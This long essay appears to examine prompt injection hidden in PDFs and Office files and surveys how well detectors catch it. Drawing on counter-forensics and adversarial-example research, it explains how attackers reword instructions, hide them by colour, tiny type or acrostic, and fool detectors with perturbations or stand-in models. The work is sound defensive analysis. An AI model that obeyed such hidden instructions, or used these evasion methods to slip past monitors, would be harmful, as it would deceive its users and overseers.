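A detector that looks only for invisible formatting would flag many harmless scans, because OCR software usually makes a scanned page searchable by placing transparent text over the picture. Comparing the page with the text avoids these false alarms because the transparent words match the words in the picture, so *T* − *O* is empty unless one of the two OCR programs made a mistake.

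Accessibility text is harder to check this way because its words need not appear on the page. A chart may come with a description for blind readers, such as "sales rose from March to June". The comparison would report the whole description as a mismatch, but it can't distinguish a faithful description from an instruction to an agent, so the content needs a separate check.

Ordinary software faults also make extracted text differ from the visible page. DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a PDF whose text layer had about 175 capitalization errors, such as "COvID" for "COVID", while the page images were correct. A comparison that ignores capitalization would not flag these errors, but the same kind of fault in digits would look exactly like an altered invoice. An operator would want to know about that difference whatever its cause.

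Some people hide instructions for defensible reasons, as ICML did in 2026. Teachers hide them to catch students who give assignments to a chatbot, and *Integrity Shield* (2026) studies hidden content as a way to protect exams. For the student's agent, this is still an indirect prompt injection.

Software could remove hidden text before the agent receives the document, so an operator may not need to decide whether the text is legitimate. Wermelinger discusses several ways to do this, including deleting content that doesn't affect the page's appearance and replacing the text layer with OCR output. He rates OCR as very expensive and very slow, and a simple checker for known hiding techniques as cheap and fast. Removal would also discard legitimate accessibility text, but an agent that can read the chart itself loses little.

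### Agents that read only the page image

Luo and colleagues argue that security-sensitive systems should render a PDF and then interpret the image. An agent built this way never receives the text layer, so most hidden text can't influence it. In Howard's experiment, the agent would have found five problems and the optional challenge. The operator could still use the comparison to detect attempts to hide something, but the agent's safety would no longer depend on it.

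Hiding by colour is a partial exception, because letters that are nearly white leave a trace in the image of a white page, although pure white ones don't. The tests with faint lettering on photographs showed that a VLM can follow instructions in letters that barely differ from their background, so an agent that reads only the image might still obey a line that its user can't see. PhantomLint could catch such a line if the document contains it as text and it resembles one of the tool's stored phrases.

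If the line is part of a picture, the text layer doesn't contain it, so the comparison can't detect it. PhantomLint looks only for extracted words that are missing from the page. Looking instead for words on the page that are missing from the text layer wouldn't solve this, because logos, charts and photographs of signs all contain such words. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that a detector may miss attacks in the rendered pixels if it examines only embedded text, and may miss content hidden in the file if it relies only on OCR.

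The comparison also misses an instruction printed in plain black type, because the page and the extracted text match. It can't detect adversarial perturbations, which contain no words, and a scanned page without a text layer passes automatically. An agent that reads only images is safer from hidden text, but this method can't find the attacks that remain.

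## Classifying PDFs by their internal structure

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) reports that rendering the pages of an academic paper and reading them with OCR took more than 20 seconds on average. A scanner that read only the file's internal structure, including the drawing commands but without executing them, took less than 0.3 seconds. Malware researchers have classified PDFs by their structure for more than a decade, but hidden instructions to a language model are harder to detect.

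### What an examiner can read in a PDF

*Solving a Little PDF Puzzle* (Stevens, 2008) lists the four parts of a simple PDF: header, objects, cross-reference table and trailer. The header gives the format version, the cross-reference table records where each object starts, and the trailer specifies which object software should read first.

The objects hold everything else. A page object refers to its fonts, its images and a content stream, the list of drawing commands, or operators, for that page. The operators select a font and size, move to a position, set a painting mode and show a string of characters. One standard painting mode makes the text invisible. A font object contains the letter shapes and usually the character table that text-extraction software uses. Metadata may name the author, the editing program and the dates the file was created and modified.

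The Eclectic Light Company's *PDF without Adobe* (2019) describes failed redactions in court documents from the case of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Black boxes drawn over the passages hid them in PDF viewers, but the words were still in the file and easy to extract.

Some PDFs also contain earlier versions of themselves. Suppose a supplier issues an invoice for 480 euros and someone later changes the total to 4,800. If the editing program saves incrementally, it leaves the original file intact and appends the changed object and a new cross-reference table. A viewer shows only the new total, but an examiner can follow the tables back and recover the original invoice.

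*In Defense of the Incremental Save* (Ekholm, 2025) recommends looking for changes to prices, names, dates and account numbers, and for a change of editing program. But a file's revision history shows only what changed, not why. One of Ekholm's examples is a receipt whose earlier version has a different customer, items and prices. This could be fraud, or a shopkeeper may have used the last receipt as a template for the next one. Filling in a form or adding a note also creates a new version.

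Many PDFs contain no earlier versions to examine. A full save rewrites the file and discards the old objects, and Ekholm says that fewer and fewer editing programs save incrementally. A PDF that an attacker creates from scratch also has no earlier version. Revision traces are therefore most useful to an agent's operator when someone has altered a genuine document, for example by changing the bank details on an invoice.

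### What plain text leaves out

Many systems flatten a PDF to plain text before any security filter examines it. Suppose a museum's leaflet contains two lines of text:

| | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| **Characters** | Open daily from 9 to 5 | Printer: use matt paper |
| **Position** | Middle of the page | Below the bottom edge |
| **Size** | 14 points | 6 points |
| **Added** | In the first version | In a later save |

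Flattening keeps only the first row and produces "Open daily from 9 to 5 Printer: use matt paper". The string doesn't show that visitors never see the second line or that someone added it later. If the harmless note to the printer were instead an instruction to a model, a filter that received only the string would have to recognize it by its wording.

### What malware classifiers achieved

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes two classifiers that detect malware from a PDF's structure. PDFrate uses 202 measurements, such as the number of script markers and the length of the author's name. Hidost treats the file as a tree and records which of 6,087 common paths from the root to an object are present. PDFrate was 99% accurate with a false positive rate of 0.2%, and Hidost was 99.8% accurate with a false positive rate below 0.06%.

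Trivial changes that left the malware working evaded both classifiers and Gmail's scanner. One earlier attempt to counter evasion by training on evasive files raised the false positive rate to as much as 85%. Evasive malware resembles harmless files, so a classifier that learns to flag it may flag them too.

Chen and colleagues therefore limited the changes that the classifier had to withstand. They counted how many branches directly under the root differ between two files, and trained the classifier *f* to minimize

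*L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + max *L*(*y*, *f*(*x̃*))

where *x* is a training file, *y* is its correct label and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. The maximum covers every version *x̃* that anyone could make by adding to one branch, or by deleting from one. A single branch can allow 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of features, far too many to try, so the software calculates an upper limit on the penalty instead.

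The table compares an ordinary neural network with two trained this way. The middle columns give the share of malware each network provably still catches after any such change. For the last column, Chen and colleagues placed the malicious part of one file inside a harmless PDF.

| Training | Harmless files flagged | Provably caught after additions to one branch | Provably caught after deletions from one branch | Caught inside a harmless PDF |
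|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 0% | 90.3% | 0% |
| Changes to one branch | 0.56% | 91.9% | 99.7% | 0% |
| The same, plus additions to all branches | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 50.8% |

The last column is the most relevant to prompt injection, since someone who hides an instruction in an invoice also starts from a harmless document. The guarantees don't cover files made this way, and only the network with the most false alarms detected any of them.

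Robust training made evasion harder but didn't prevent it. Attackers who could change more than one branch eventually got every test file past the second network, although they had to change up to 3.6 times as many features as with the ordinary one. An attacker who knew how the third network was defended lowered its detection rate to 44% in three weeks.

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retested one of these robust classifiers, apparently the third, on a wider collection of PDFs. Its accuracy fell from 99.2% to 85.2%. It still caught 97% of the malware but now flagged about 25% of the harmless files, which were more varied than those it was trained on.

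Liu and colleagues' own classifier treats each object as a block of program code and learns from the network of references between objects. The best locally run version was 99.9% accurate on the original collection and 96.6% on the wider one, where it flagged 4.8% of harmless files. It also caught all the malware placed inside harmless PDFs. However, they had pre-trained its language model on files from both collections, so the wider one wasn't entirely new to it. When they pre-trained on the original collection alone, accuracy on the wider one was 94.4%, and the classifier caught only 42% of the malware inside harmless PDFs.

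They also tested the best version without the references between objects. The classifier no longer caught any of the malware inside harmless PDFs, but its accuracy on the wider collection hardly changed, at 96.1%, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed this weakness.

### The CrackedPDFs benchmark

A hidden instruction doesn't need the unusual objects that malware does, so a PDF's structure may not reveal it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested this in July 2026 with *CrackedPDFs*, a collection of 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 base documents.

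Software generated the base documents from 14 templates for one-page invoices, memos, worksheets, notices and similar files. The collection contains clean originals, copies with a hidden instruction, and harmless counterparts matched to those copies. The copies with a hidden instruction, such as to reveal private data or slant a summary, make up a third of the files (9,774). Software checked that each instruction could be extracted but wasn't visible on the page.

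All versions of a base document went into the same set, whether training, validation or test. Otherwise, a classifier could do well on the test set by remembering documents from training. The test set has 973 files with instructions and 1,946 harmless files, half of which are matched counterparts of the files with instructions.

Two models received only structural measurements, such as how much text was white, tiny or off the page. PromptGuard, a text classifier that Meta trained to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks, received only the extracted text. The hybrid detector received both, after software had removed certain telltale markers from the text.

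| Detector | Input | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | Structure | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | – | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression | Structure | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF) | Extracted text with markers | 1.000, rejected |

Flagging every file would give a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. Logistic regression on structure was therefore no better than flagging everything, and XGBoost was only moderately better.

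PromptGuard scored even lower because it caught only 25.2% of the attacks. But its F1 implies a precision of about 0.86, or roughly 40 false alarms among the 1,946 harmless files, so an operator might well prefer it to a detector that flags everything.

The matched counterparts are probably why structure alone did so badly. The paper doesn't describe how they differ from the originals, but if they contain harmless text in the same unusual places, operator counts can't separate them from the attacks. Real documents pose the same problem. The structure can show that the note on the museum's leaflet lies off the page, but not whether it is meant for a printer or a language model.

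The hybrid detector caught 971 of the 973 attacks and flagged 78 harmless files, a false positive rate of 4.0%. Its accuracy on the attacks and their counterparts alone was 95.9%, so at least 77 of the 78 false alarms were counterparts. It therefore flagged about 8% of the counterparts and almost none of the clean originals. The 4.0% rate depends on the mix of files in the test, so an inbox with a higher proportion of unusual documents would produce more false alarms.

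The detector also scored the attack higher than its counterpart in all 973 pairs. A counterpart could still cause a false alarm if its score was above the threshold. Given the AUROC of 0.998, a higher threshold would probably have removed many of the false alarms with few additional missed attacks.

The hybrid did far better than either structure-only model, but the paper gives no score for the cleaned text alone, so it is hard to tell how much the structure contributed. The text may account for most of the hybrid's performance.

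### Why a perfect score counted against a detector

The word-frequency model, which gives more weight to words that occur often in a file but appear in few others, classified every test file correctly. Thienpreecha and Subramanian then looked at the words with the most weight and found markers that their own software had placed around the hidden instructions to check whether the insertion had worked. A classifier that relies on these markers, an example of what researchers call shortcut learning, scores perfectly on CrackedPDFs but is useless against an attacker, who has no reason to include them.

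For the hybrid detector, they removed the markers and confirmed that none remained among its features. They also retrained the models with randomly shuffled labels. The hybrid's F1 fell to 0.500 and its AUROC to 0.507, as expected if the test files don't leak the labels in some other way. However, this test can't rule out a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between a marker and its label. The word-frequency model would presumably have failed in the same way.

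The hybrid may still have relied on phrases it learned in training that appeared again in the test. The split keeps versions of the same base document together, but the same hidden messages may appear in both the training and test sets.

A harder test left one family of attacks out of the training data. When the hidden message was an acrostic, spelled out by the first letters of successive lines or words, the hybrid ranked the attack above its counterpart in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance. The words of an acrostic can be innocent, so a detector that depends on wording has little evidence to use. When the left-out family used tiny characters, the hybrid ranked every pair correctly but its F1 was low, so the threshold didn't work for that family.

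CrackedPDFs also contains no scans, long documents or attacks by someone who knew the detector. Thienpreecha and Subramanian say their results don't establish robustness to any of these, or to ordinary PDFs from other sources.

Other tests of injection detectors have similar problems. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) acknowledges that one of its tests was designed with knowledge of what two of its detectors measured, so a perfect F1 on that test wasn't a true held-out result. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a language model paraphrased every harmless example, so the false positive rates may not apply to text that people wrote.

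*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much such tests can overstate a classifier's performance. It combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. Eleven of them contained only one or the other, so a classifier can do well on these by recognizing the dataset. A classifier that used a language model's internal vectors had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. A separate classifier identified which dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time.

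In the same comparison, PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections while flagging 0.4% of harmless text, which suggests that PromptGuard's poor result on CrackedPDFs wasn't peculiar to that benchmark. Of two other text classifiers, ProtectAI's caught 8% of indirect injections, while deepset's caught nearly all attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless text.

### Natural documents, email and Office files

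No one seems to have repeated the CrackedPDFs test on PDFs collected from real use, with real attacks. Liu and Ming ran their structural scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers, which gives a rough idea of the false positive rate. The rules for hidden text flagged 0.48% of the web files and 0.11% of the papers. These rates are surprisingly low, given how many scans contain invisible OCR text, so the rules presumably make an exception for it.

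The font rules flagged 0.24% of the web files but 6.81% of the papers. Liu and Ming checked 30 of the flagged fonts and found them all harmless. Most came from TeX, the typesetting software that many scientists use. They recommend using the scanner to choose files for a closer check, not to block them. The scanner recognized all 25 of their own methods for making a page and its text differ, but they had written each rule for the example it was tested on, so this is weak evidence of how many real attacks it would catch.

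The BrowseSafe++ benchmark by Chen and colleagues contains 38,675 pairs of web pages. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with the page, and is most often English text on a page in another language. A detector could learn to rely on this mismatch, which would work until attackers wrote in the page's language.

Most email tests examine the wording of messages, not their structure. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses attacks that people submitted in a public challenge against an email assistant. Only 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second achieved everything the attacker wanted. A detector meant to catch these fully successful attacks would therefore be more than 99% accurate even if it never raised an alarm. When Fomin left the Enron archive of real office email out of training, the classifier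 flagged about 17% of the archive's harmless messages.

Office files have even more places for text that a reader doesn't normally see. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) examined 2,229 real files and found speaker notes in 71% of presentations, hidden text in 7% of Word documents and hidden sheets in 6% of spreadsheets. A detector that flagged all of these would flag most presentations. Murray suggests converting Word files to PDF before checking them, but the conversion may discard text that an agent would extract from the original.

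Li also tested attacks that contain no instruction. In one, a spreadsheet stores a total of 1,000,000 but displays $1,000, because its number format shows thousands. Seven of eight commercial assistants and coding agents reported the stored number without comment in at least nine out of ten trials. The spreadsheet contains no suspicious wording, and its structure isn't suspicious either, since 7% of the real spreadsheets also displayed a value that differed materially from the stored one.

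Li's defence, Prism, works out what a person would see by applying the format's own display rules to the file, which takes about half a millisecond. It then compares the result with the text the model would receive. This makes better use of structure than counting unusual features, because speaker notes or a number format trigger an alarm only if they change what the model receives. Prism recovered the visible content of all 28 further attack files, which varied the wording, values and hiding places.

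Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%. With so few files, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 6%. The files came from a software library's test collection, which probably has more unusual files than an ordinary inbox, and several of the flagged files had real differences, such as text outside the visible slide. The display rules don't fix the order in which someone reads the boxes on a slide, so Prism has to render almost every presentation, which takes about 12 seconds. In a separate test, very small type got past the fast check, and Li hasn't yet tested whether rendering would catch it.

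## What counter-forensics research predicts

Most detectors of crafted VLM inputs have been tested only against attackers who did not try to evade them. Photo forensics began the same way, with researchers inventing many tests for edited pictures before some of them asked how a forger would respond. Their field, counter-forensics, studies how forgers remove or imitate the traces that forensic tests rely on, and many promising detectors have since failed against these methods.

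### Hiding the traces of editing

A forger who pastes a person into a photograph often has to resize the cut-out first, which leaves a pattern that detectors look for. For example, enlarging a row of pixels with the values 100, 110 and 130 by simple interpolation gives 100, 105, 110, 120 and 130, where every second value is the average of its two neighbours.

*Hiding Traces of Resampling in Digital Images* (Kirchner and Böhme, 2008) showed that a forger can resize and rotate pictures while mostly avoiding the pattern that resampling leaves. Matthew Stamm and colleagues later disguised JPEG compression by filling the gaps it leaves in the histogram of coefficients. *Counter-Forensics* (Böhme and Kirchner, 2012) surveyed these and other early attacks. The table gives the share of altered images that a detector caught.

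| What the forger hides | Ordinary alteration | Disguised alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing or rotation | Most | 10–20% |
| Contrast enhancement | All | None, at a false positive rate of 5% |
| Earlier JPEG compression | Not reported, probably nearly all | 4–18%, depending on quality |
| Damage to the colour-filter pattern | All | None |

These attacks were very successful, but each had to pass only one known detector, and some left new traces. The artificial colour-filter patterns, for example, matched the expected pattern better than those of real photographs did, which could make an examiner suspicious. Böhme and Kirchner also suspected that disguised resizing leaves traces, and a later paper, *Revealing Traces of Image Resampling and Resampling Antiforensics*, set out to detect it. *Countering Counter-Forensics* (Lai and Böhme, 2011) was among the papers that questioned whether the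 JPEG disguise was undetectable.

Forgers can imitate a camera's sensor fingerprint too. In one experiment with 350 images, researchers replaced one Canon camera's fingerprint with another's, and a simple correlation test then attributed the pictures to the wrong camera. An examiner may still detect the forgery by comparing the suspect picture with the photographs the forger used to estimate the fingerprint. A company that accepts only pictures taken in its own app can't treat a matching fingerprint as proof, especially if the employee's other photographs are online.

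### Robustness is not security

Böhme and Kirchner call a detector robust if it stays reliable after legitimate processing, such as compression by a messaging service, and secure if it still detects alterations that someone has deliberately concealed. Most of the papers they surveyed measured only robustness, usually by recompressing the test images. Security requires robustness, because a forger can recompress an image too, but a robust detector may still be easy to fool on purpose.

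Counter-forensic attacks differ in when the forger deals with the traces of editing. A post-processing attack removes them from a finished forgery, as when someone pastes an instruction into a photograph and then smooths its edges. An integrated attack replaces the editing step with one that doesn't leave those traces. An example is an adversarial perturbation computed from the start to fool both the model and a detector.

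A targeted attack exploits the weaknesses of one detector, while a universal attack tries to pass tests that the forger doesn't know about. Universal attacks are much harder, and applying every known targeted attack in turn doesn't produce one, because each can disturb what the others have repaired. Heavy compression comes closest to an easy universal attack because it erases many traces at once. It makes a picture look less like a camera original, but an agent's operator can hardly treat that as suspicious when so many harmless pictures arrive in the same condition.

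In theory, a forger is safe from every possible test if disguised forgeries follow the same probability distribution as authentic images. Böhme and Kirchner measure how far they fall short by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*D*(*P*₀ ‖ *P*₁) = Σ *P*₀(*I*) log (*P*₀(*I*) / *P*₁(*I*))

where *P*₀(*I*) is the probability of image *I* among authentic images and *P*₁(*I*) its probability among disguised forgeries. At zero, examining the image gives no information about which kind it is. Nobody knows either distribution, so both sides work with simplified models of what images look like, and Böhme and Kirchner describe their contest as a competition for the best model.

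### The source identification game

*The Source Identification Game* (2013) analyzes what happens when attacker and defender both play as well as they can, since studying one attack and one countermeasure at a time can go on forever. In the game, source *X* produces normal sequences of values and source *Y* produces abnormal ones. The defender receives a sequence of length *n* and has to decide whether it came from *X*. The attacker tries to alter a sequence from *Y* so that the defender attributes it to *X*.

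| | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows** | The distributions *P*(*X*) and *P*(*Y*), and the rules of the game | The same |
| **Chooses** | Which histograms of values to accept as normal | How to change the sequence |
| **Limit** | False positive probability of at most 2^(−*λn*) | Average change per value of at most *L* |
| **Wants** | As few missed attacks as possible | As many as possible |

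The payoff is the probability of a missed attack, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side chooses its strategy in advance, without seeing the other's.

The defender has a rule that is best whatever the attacker does, at least for long sequences. It accepts a sequence with histogram *P* if

*D*(*P* ‖ *P*(*X*)) < *λ* − *k* log(*n* + 1) / *n*

where *k* is the number of different values a symbol can take. The last term shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. The attacker's best reply is to use the permitted changes to bring the histogram as close to *P*(*X*) as possible. Neither player can do better by choosing differently, which is what equilibrium means here. The defender doesn't benefit from keeping the rule secret either, because a rational attacker would expect it anyway.

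Who wins then depends on how far apart the sources are. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, measure this by the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions are heaps of earth, it is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other:

EMD = min Σ *S*(*i*, *j*) *d*(*i*, *j*)

where *S*(*i*, *j*) is the share moved from value *i* to value *j*, and *d*(*i*, *j*) is the cost of that move. If the distance is greater than *L*, the defender can make both kinds of error as rare as desired by examining a long enough sequence. If it is equal to *L* or smaller, no amount of data is enough. Barni and Tondi call this distance the security margin.

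As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 residuals from a clean picture contain 250 of −1, 500 of 0 and 250 of 1, while a perturbed picture has 300, 400 and 300. Moving 50 residuals from −1 to 0 and another 50 from 1 to 0 makes the histograms equal. This changes 100 of the 1,000 values by one level, so the distance is 0.1. An attacker who can afford an average change of 0.1 wins, and one who can afford only 0.05 eventually loses. (In a real picture, changing one pixel also changes the residuals around it.)

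The game also shows why passing a robustness test is such weak evidence of security. Suppose *X* produces 70% ones and *Y* produces 50%. An attacker who may change a fifth of the symbols in a sequence from *Y* can turn zeros into ones until 70% are ones, and the defender can no longer tell the sources apart. Random noise that flips a fifth of the symbols turns about as many ones into zeros as zeros into ones, so the sequence still has about 50% ones and the defender still recognizes it as coming from *Y*.

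Real defenders and attackers have to learn what is normal from examples. Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, found that this helps the attacker when the false positive requirement is fixed. But they proved in a 2014 paper that the security margin stays the same even if the two sides learn from different examples, as long as both have enough. Hiding the training data therefore doesn't let a defender tell apart two sources that are too close together.

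*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) extends the analysis to attackers who can alter sequences from both sources. An attacker might do this to trigger false alarms on harmless files until the operator turns the detector off.

The defender in these games looks only at how often each value occurs, not at their order. Steganalysis features such as SPAM also use the order, so a real defender may do better than the theory suggests. The attacker's task is also easier than a real one, because the altered sequence only has to pass the defender's test. The simplest way to make a perturbed picture look clean is to remove the perturbation, which would win the game but leave the agent unaffected. The theory therefore shows when a trace can be hidden, but not whether the attack would still work afterwards.

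### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

In 2012, Böhme and Kirchner found it reassuring that nobody had published an attack on forensic methods based on machine learning, but such attacks have since been published. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors that other researchers had proposed in seven papers, mostly within the previous year. They considered attackers who didn't know about the detector, those who knew everything about it, and those who knew its design and training method but couldn't access the trained detector.

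Six of the ten detectors worked much less well than their developers believed when tested against a stronger attack than the original papers had used, even though the attacker wasn't trying to evade them. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only with simple images. The table shows three of the detectors. Its last column compares the perturbation with one that only had to fool the unprotected classifier.

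| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knew it | Size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "attack" category (MNIST digits) | 98.5% caught | Succeeded every time | 10% larger |
| Network that examines the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10 photographs) | 81% caught, 28% false positives | Completely defeated it | 34% larger |
| Random dropout (CIFAR-10 photographs) | 95% caught | Succeeded 98% of the time | About five times as large |

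The dropout detector randomly turns off different parts of the classifier on each run and flags an input if the classifier's answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors that they hadn't completely broken, although the larger perturbations needed to evade it were still invisible on CIFAR-10. Their first attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the images, but a better attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly secure, so one failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a detector is safe.

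Another detector relied on a peculiarity of MNIST, where clean images have border pixels of exactly zero and the attacked copies had slightly higher values. This difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could have avoided it on MNIST by leaving the border unchanged. The white background of a screenshot may make a detector look effective in the same way, but an attacker could confine the perturbation to a photograph on the page.

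Carlini and Wagner recommend testing a detector on more than one kind of image and against the strongest known attacks, including ones designed to defeat it. They also ask researchers to release their code and to report, at minimum, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Few detectors for VLM inputs meet this standard, although response profiles, VLMGuard and ScaleGuard were tested against attackers who knew the detector.

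### Detectors of synthetic images

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) tested a forensic detector that seemed unusually robust. It recognized images from ten generators it had not been trained on, and ordinary compression and blurring hardly affected it.

| What happened to the synthetic images | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97 |
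| Ordinary compression and blurring | Above 0.94 |
| Attack with full access, changing each pixel value by at most one grey level | 0.0005 |
| Attack with full access, adding one reusable patch that covers 1% of the picture | 0.085 |
| Attack with full access, changing how a generator draws its pictures | 0.17 |
| Attack without access to the detector | 0.22 |

An AUROC close to zero is worse than chance because the detector almost always rates the synthetic picture as more authentic than the real one. Fooling forensic detectors also took perturbations only about a tenth as large as those needed to fool ordinary image classifiers. One likely reason is that the traces these detectors rely on are faint.

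For the attack without access to the target detector, Carlini and Farid trained their own detector with a different network and different images, then computed perturbations that fooled it. The perturbations still worked on the target, even though the stand-in was clearly worse than the target, with an AUROC of 0.85.

Attackers could also get real pictures classified as synthetic, though this took more changes. To get half the images misclassified, they had to alter just under 7% of the pixels in a real picture, compared with 1% in a synthetic one.

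Later work extended these attacks to other detectors, but *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024) notes that the extensions it reviewed didn't cover more modern detectors. *RAID* (2025) is a benchmark for testing detectors of synthetic images against adversarial attacks. In Qian's *JECA²* (2026), perturbations computed with full access to a forensic VLM made it accept 80.3% of the forged images it had previously caught, but the attack succeeded only 11.9% to 18.2% of the time when transferred to three closed general-purpose VLMs.

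### The arms-race argument

These results suggest a general argument against relying on any forensic detector:

1. Attackers eventually learn how the detector works.
2. The traces it measures are side effects that the attacker doesn't need.
3. An attacker can remove those side effects and keep the attack working.
4. The attacker moves last, after the defender has chosen the detector.

If all four premises are true, a detector that works today will stop working once enough attackers have a reason to defeat it. The first and last premises are mostly about how an operator uses the detector. The second and third depend on the kind of attack, and I expect most of the disagreement to be about them.

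### Keeping the detector secret

Böhme and Kirchner consider the benefits of keeping forensic methods secret temporary and highly uncertain, partly because forensic evidence has to withstand examination by independent experts in court. An agent's operator doesn't have to meet that requirement, so they could probably keep a detector secret for longer.

Keeping a detector's details secret doesn't help much if the attacker knows what kind of detector to expect, as the stand-in experiment showed. An attacker who doesn't know whether the operator uses steganalysis, OCR or both has a harder task, but how much harder is unclear because the main experiments assumed the attacker knew at least the general approach.

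An attacker can also keep trying. Carlini and Farid point out that if a detector catches 90% of fake profile pictures, a forger needs ten uploads on average to get one through. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody responds to the earlier detections. An operator who blocks the sender after one alarm would stop 90% of such attackers at the first attempt. But blocking doesn't help if attackers can easily open new accounts, or buy the same commercial agent and practise on their own copy.

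Secrecy also has a drawback for the operator. Outside researchers can't test a detector they don't know about, so the operator may learn of a weakness only after an attacker has used it.

### Side effects and necessary traces

The regular pattern left by resizing does nothing to make a forged picture convincing. The noise statistics of an adversarial perturbation seem similarly incidental, because the attacker needs to change the model's vectors in a particular way, and many different pixel patterns may do that. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no intrinsic property was known to separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. Such a property may still exist, but their conclusion is a good reason not to assume that attacks will always leave the traces they leave today.

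Some traces are part of the attack itself. If an attacker removes the mismatch between what a page displays and its hidden text, either the hidden words become visible or the agent no longer receives them. An attack that relies on image resizing likewise needs the large and small versions to differ. The history of counter-forensics gives little reason to expect these differences to disappear, because it describes forgers removing traces that their forgeries didn't need.

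A detector often checks for something easier to find than the trace an attack must leave, such as PhantomLint's stored phrases, letters that OCR can read, or the attack families that the hybrid detector in CrackedPDFs had seen in training. The attacker can then keep the necessary part of the attack and change only what the detector checks. A defender can narrow this gap by extracting text exactly as the agent does, but still needs a reliable way to decide what a person would see.

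An attacker can often get readable instructions past a text detector such as PromptArmor by rewording them. But the instructions still have to lead the agent to do something its user didn't ask for, and no rewording removes that conflict. Detecting the conflict takes judgement, usually by another language model, which the attacker can also try to mislead.

### The cost of removing a trace

A perturbation has to survive any processing of the image before the model receives it. One of Carlini and Farid's first attacks made such small changes that saving the image as an ordinary PNG file destroyed them, but a refined version survived both PNG and JPEG. Resizing and compression also make detection harder. Carlini and Farid write that ordinary processing alone often lowers a detector's true positive rate by more than ten percentage points. It isn't clear whether processing helps attackers or defenders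 more, and the answer may differ between systems.

Using several detectors is a more promising reply. Popescu and Farid, who developed early tests for edited photographs, predicted that fooling all the detectors at once would get harder as more were added. Böhme and Kirchner found this plausible but asked researchers to measure how much harder it would be.

If each of three detectors missed 30% of attacks independently, all three would miss only 2.7%. But an attacker who knows the detectors can look for an image that passes all three, so the misses won't be independent. Adding another neural network may help very little, since fooling a classifier and a detector together is much like fooling one larger network. Detectors that look different can also share a weakness. Bonnet and colleagues designed perturbations to be less detectable, and these got past both SRNet and the colour rich model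 because both rely on pixel noise.

Combining detectors makes more sense when evading one makes it harder to evade another. Faint letters may get past OCR but disappear from simplified copies of a screenshot, while bolder letters would survive simplification but be easier for OCR to read. I'd put more weight on such trade-offs than on the number of detectors, although this example is conjecture.

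The best defense for operators of closed models may be that attackers can't access the models' internals. An attacker then has to craft a perturbation that steers a model they can't examine and also gets past a detector they don't know. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, perturbations that steered open models had little effect on GPT-4o. This protection could weaken if transfer attacks improve. It also doesn't stop attacks that use written instructions, since writing them requires no access to the model's internals.

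### Who moves last

Carlini and Farid argue that the answer depends on the time available. A forger can study a deployed detector and respond to it within hours or days, but over months or years the defender learns the forger's methods and can find the old fakes.

An agent is closer to the first situation, since it may act on a file within seconds of receiving it. A better detector six months later could help the operator find the invoices that changed a supplier's bank details, but it couldn't recall the payments. If the agent only prepares payments and a person releases them at the end of the week, the defender has more time, though probably not enough to develop a new detector.

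Retraining a detector clearly helps against attacks that have already appeared, and the detector will keep catching attackers who don't adapt. But in Carlini and Wagner's tests, the retrained classifier caught 98.5% of ordinary attacks and none of those designed against it, which needed perturbations only 10% larger. The defender would have to keep collecting new attacks and retraining on them, and some attacks would succeed in the meantime.

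In the source identification game, by contrast, the attacker gains no advantage from moving last, because the defender's best rule is the same whatever the attacker does. The distance between the sources determines who wins. This suggests that the order of moves matters in practice mainly because real detectors are far from the best rule. An operator who finds a property that every attack needs has less reason to worry about the attacker moving last.

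Even a detector that a determined attacker can defeat may be worth having. Carlini and Farid give the example of Andrew Walz, a fictional candidate for the US Congress whom a 17-year-old student invented in 2020, using a generated face from a public website. A detector would have made the prank harder, because the student would have needed another picture or some way to disguise this one. They also warn that a forged picture gains credibility when it passes a detector. An operator might likewise trust a scan too much and give an agent more freedom with files that have passed it.

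### Where the prediction is strong and where it is weak

The table applies the arms-race argument to the four classes of crafted input. A strong prediction means the detector is likely to fail against attackers who adapt to it.

| Crafted input | What the detector measures | Can the attacker avoid it and keep the attack? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
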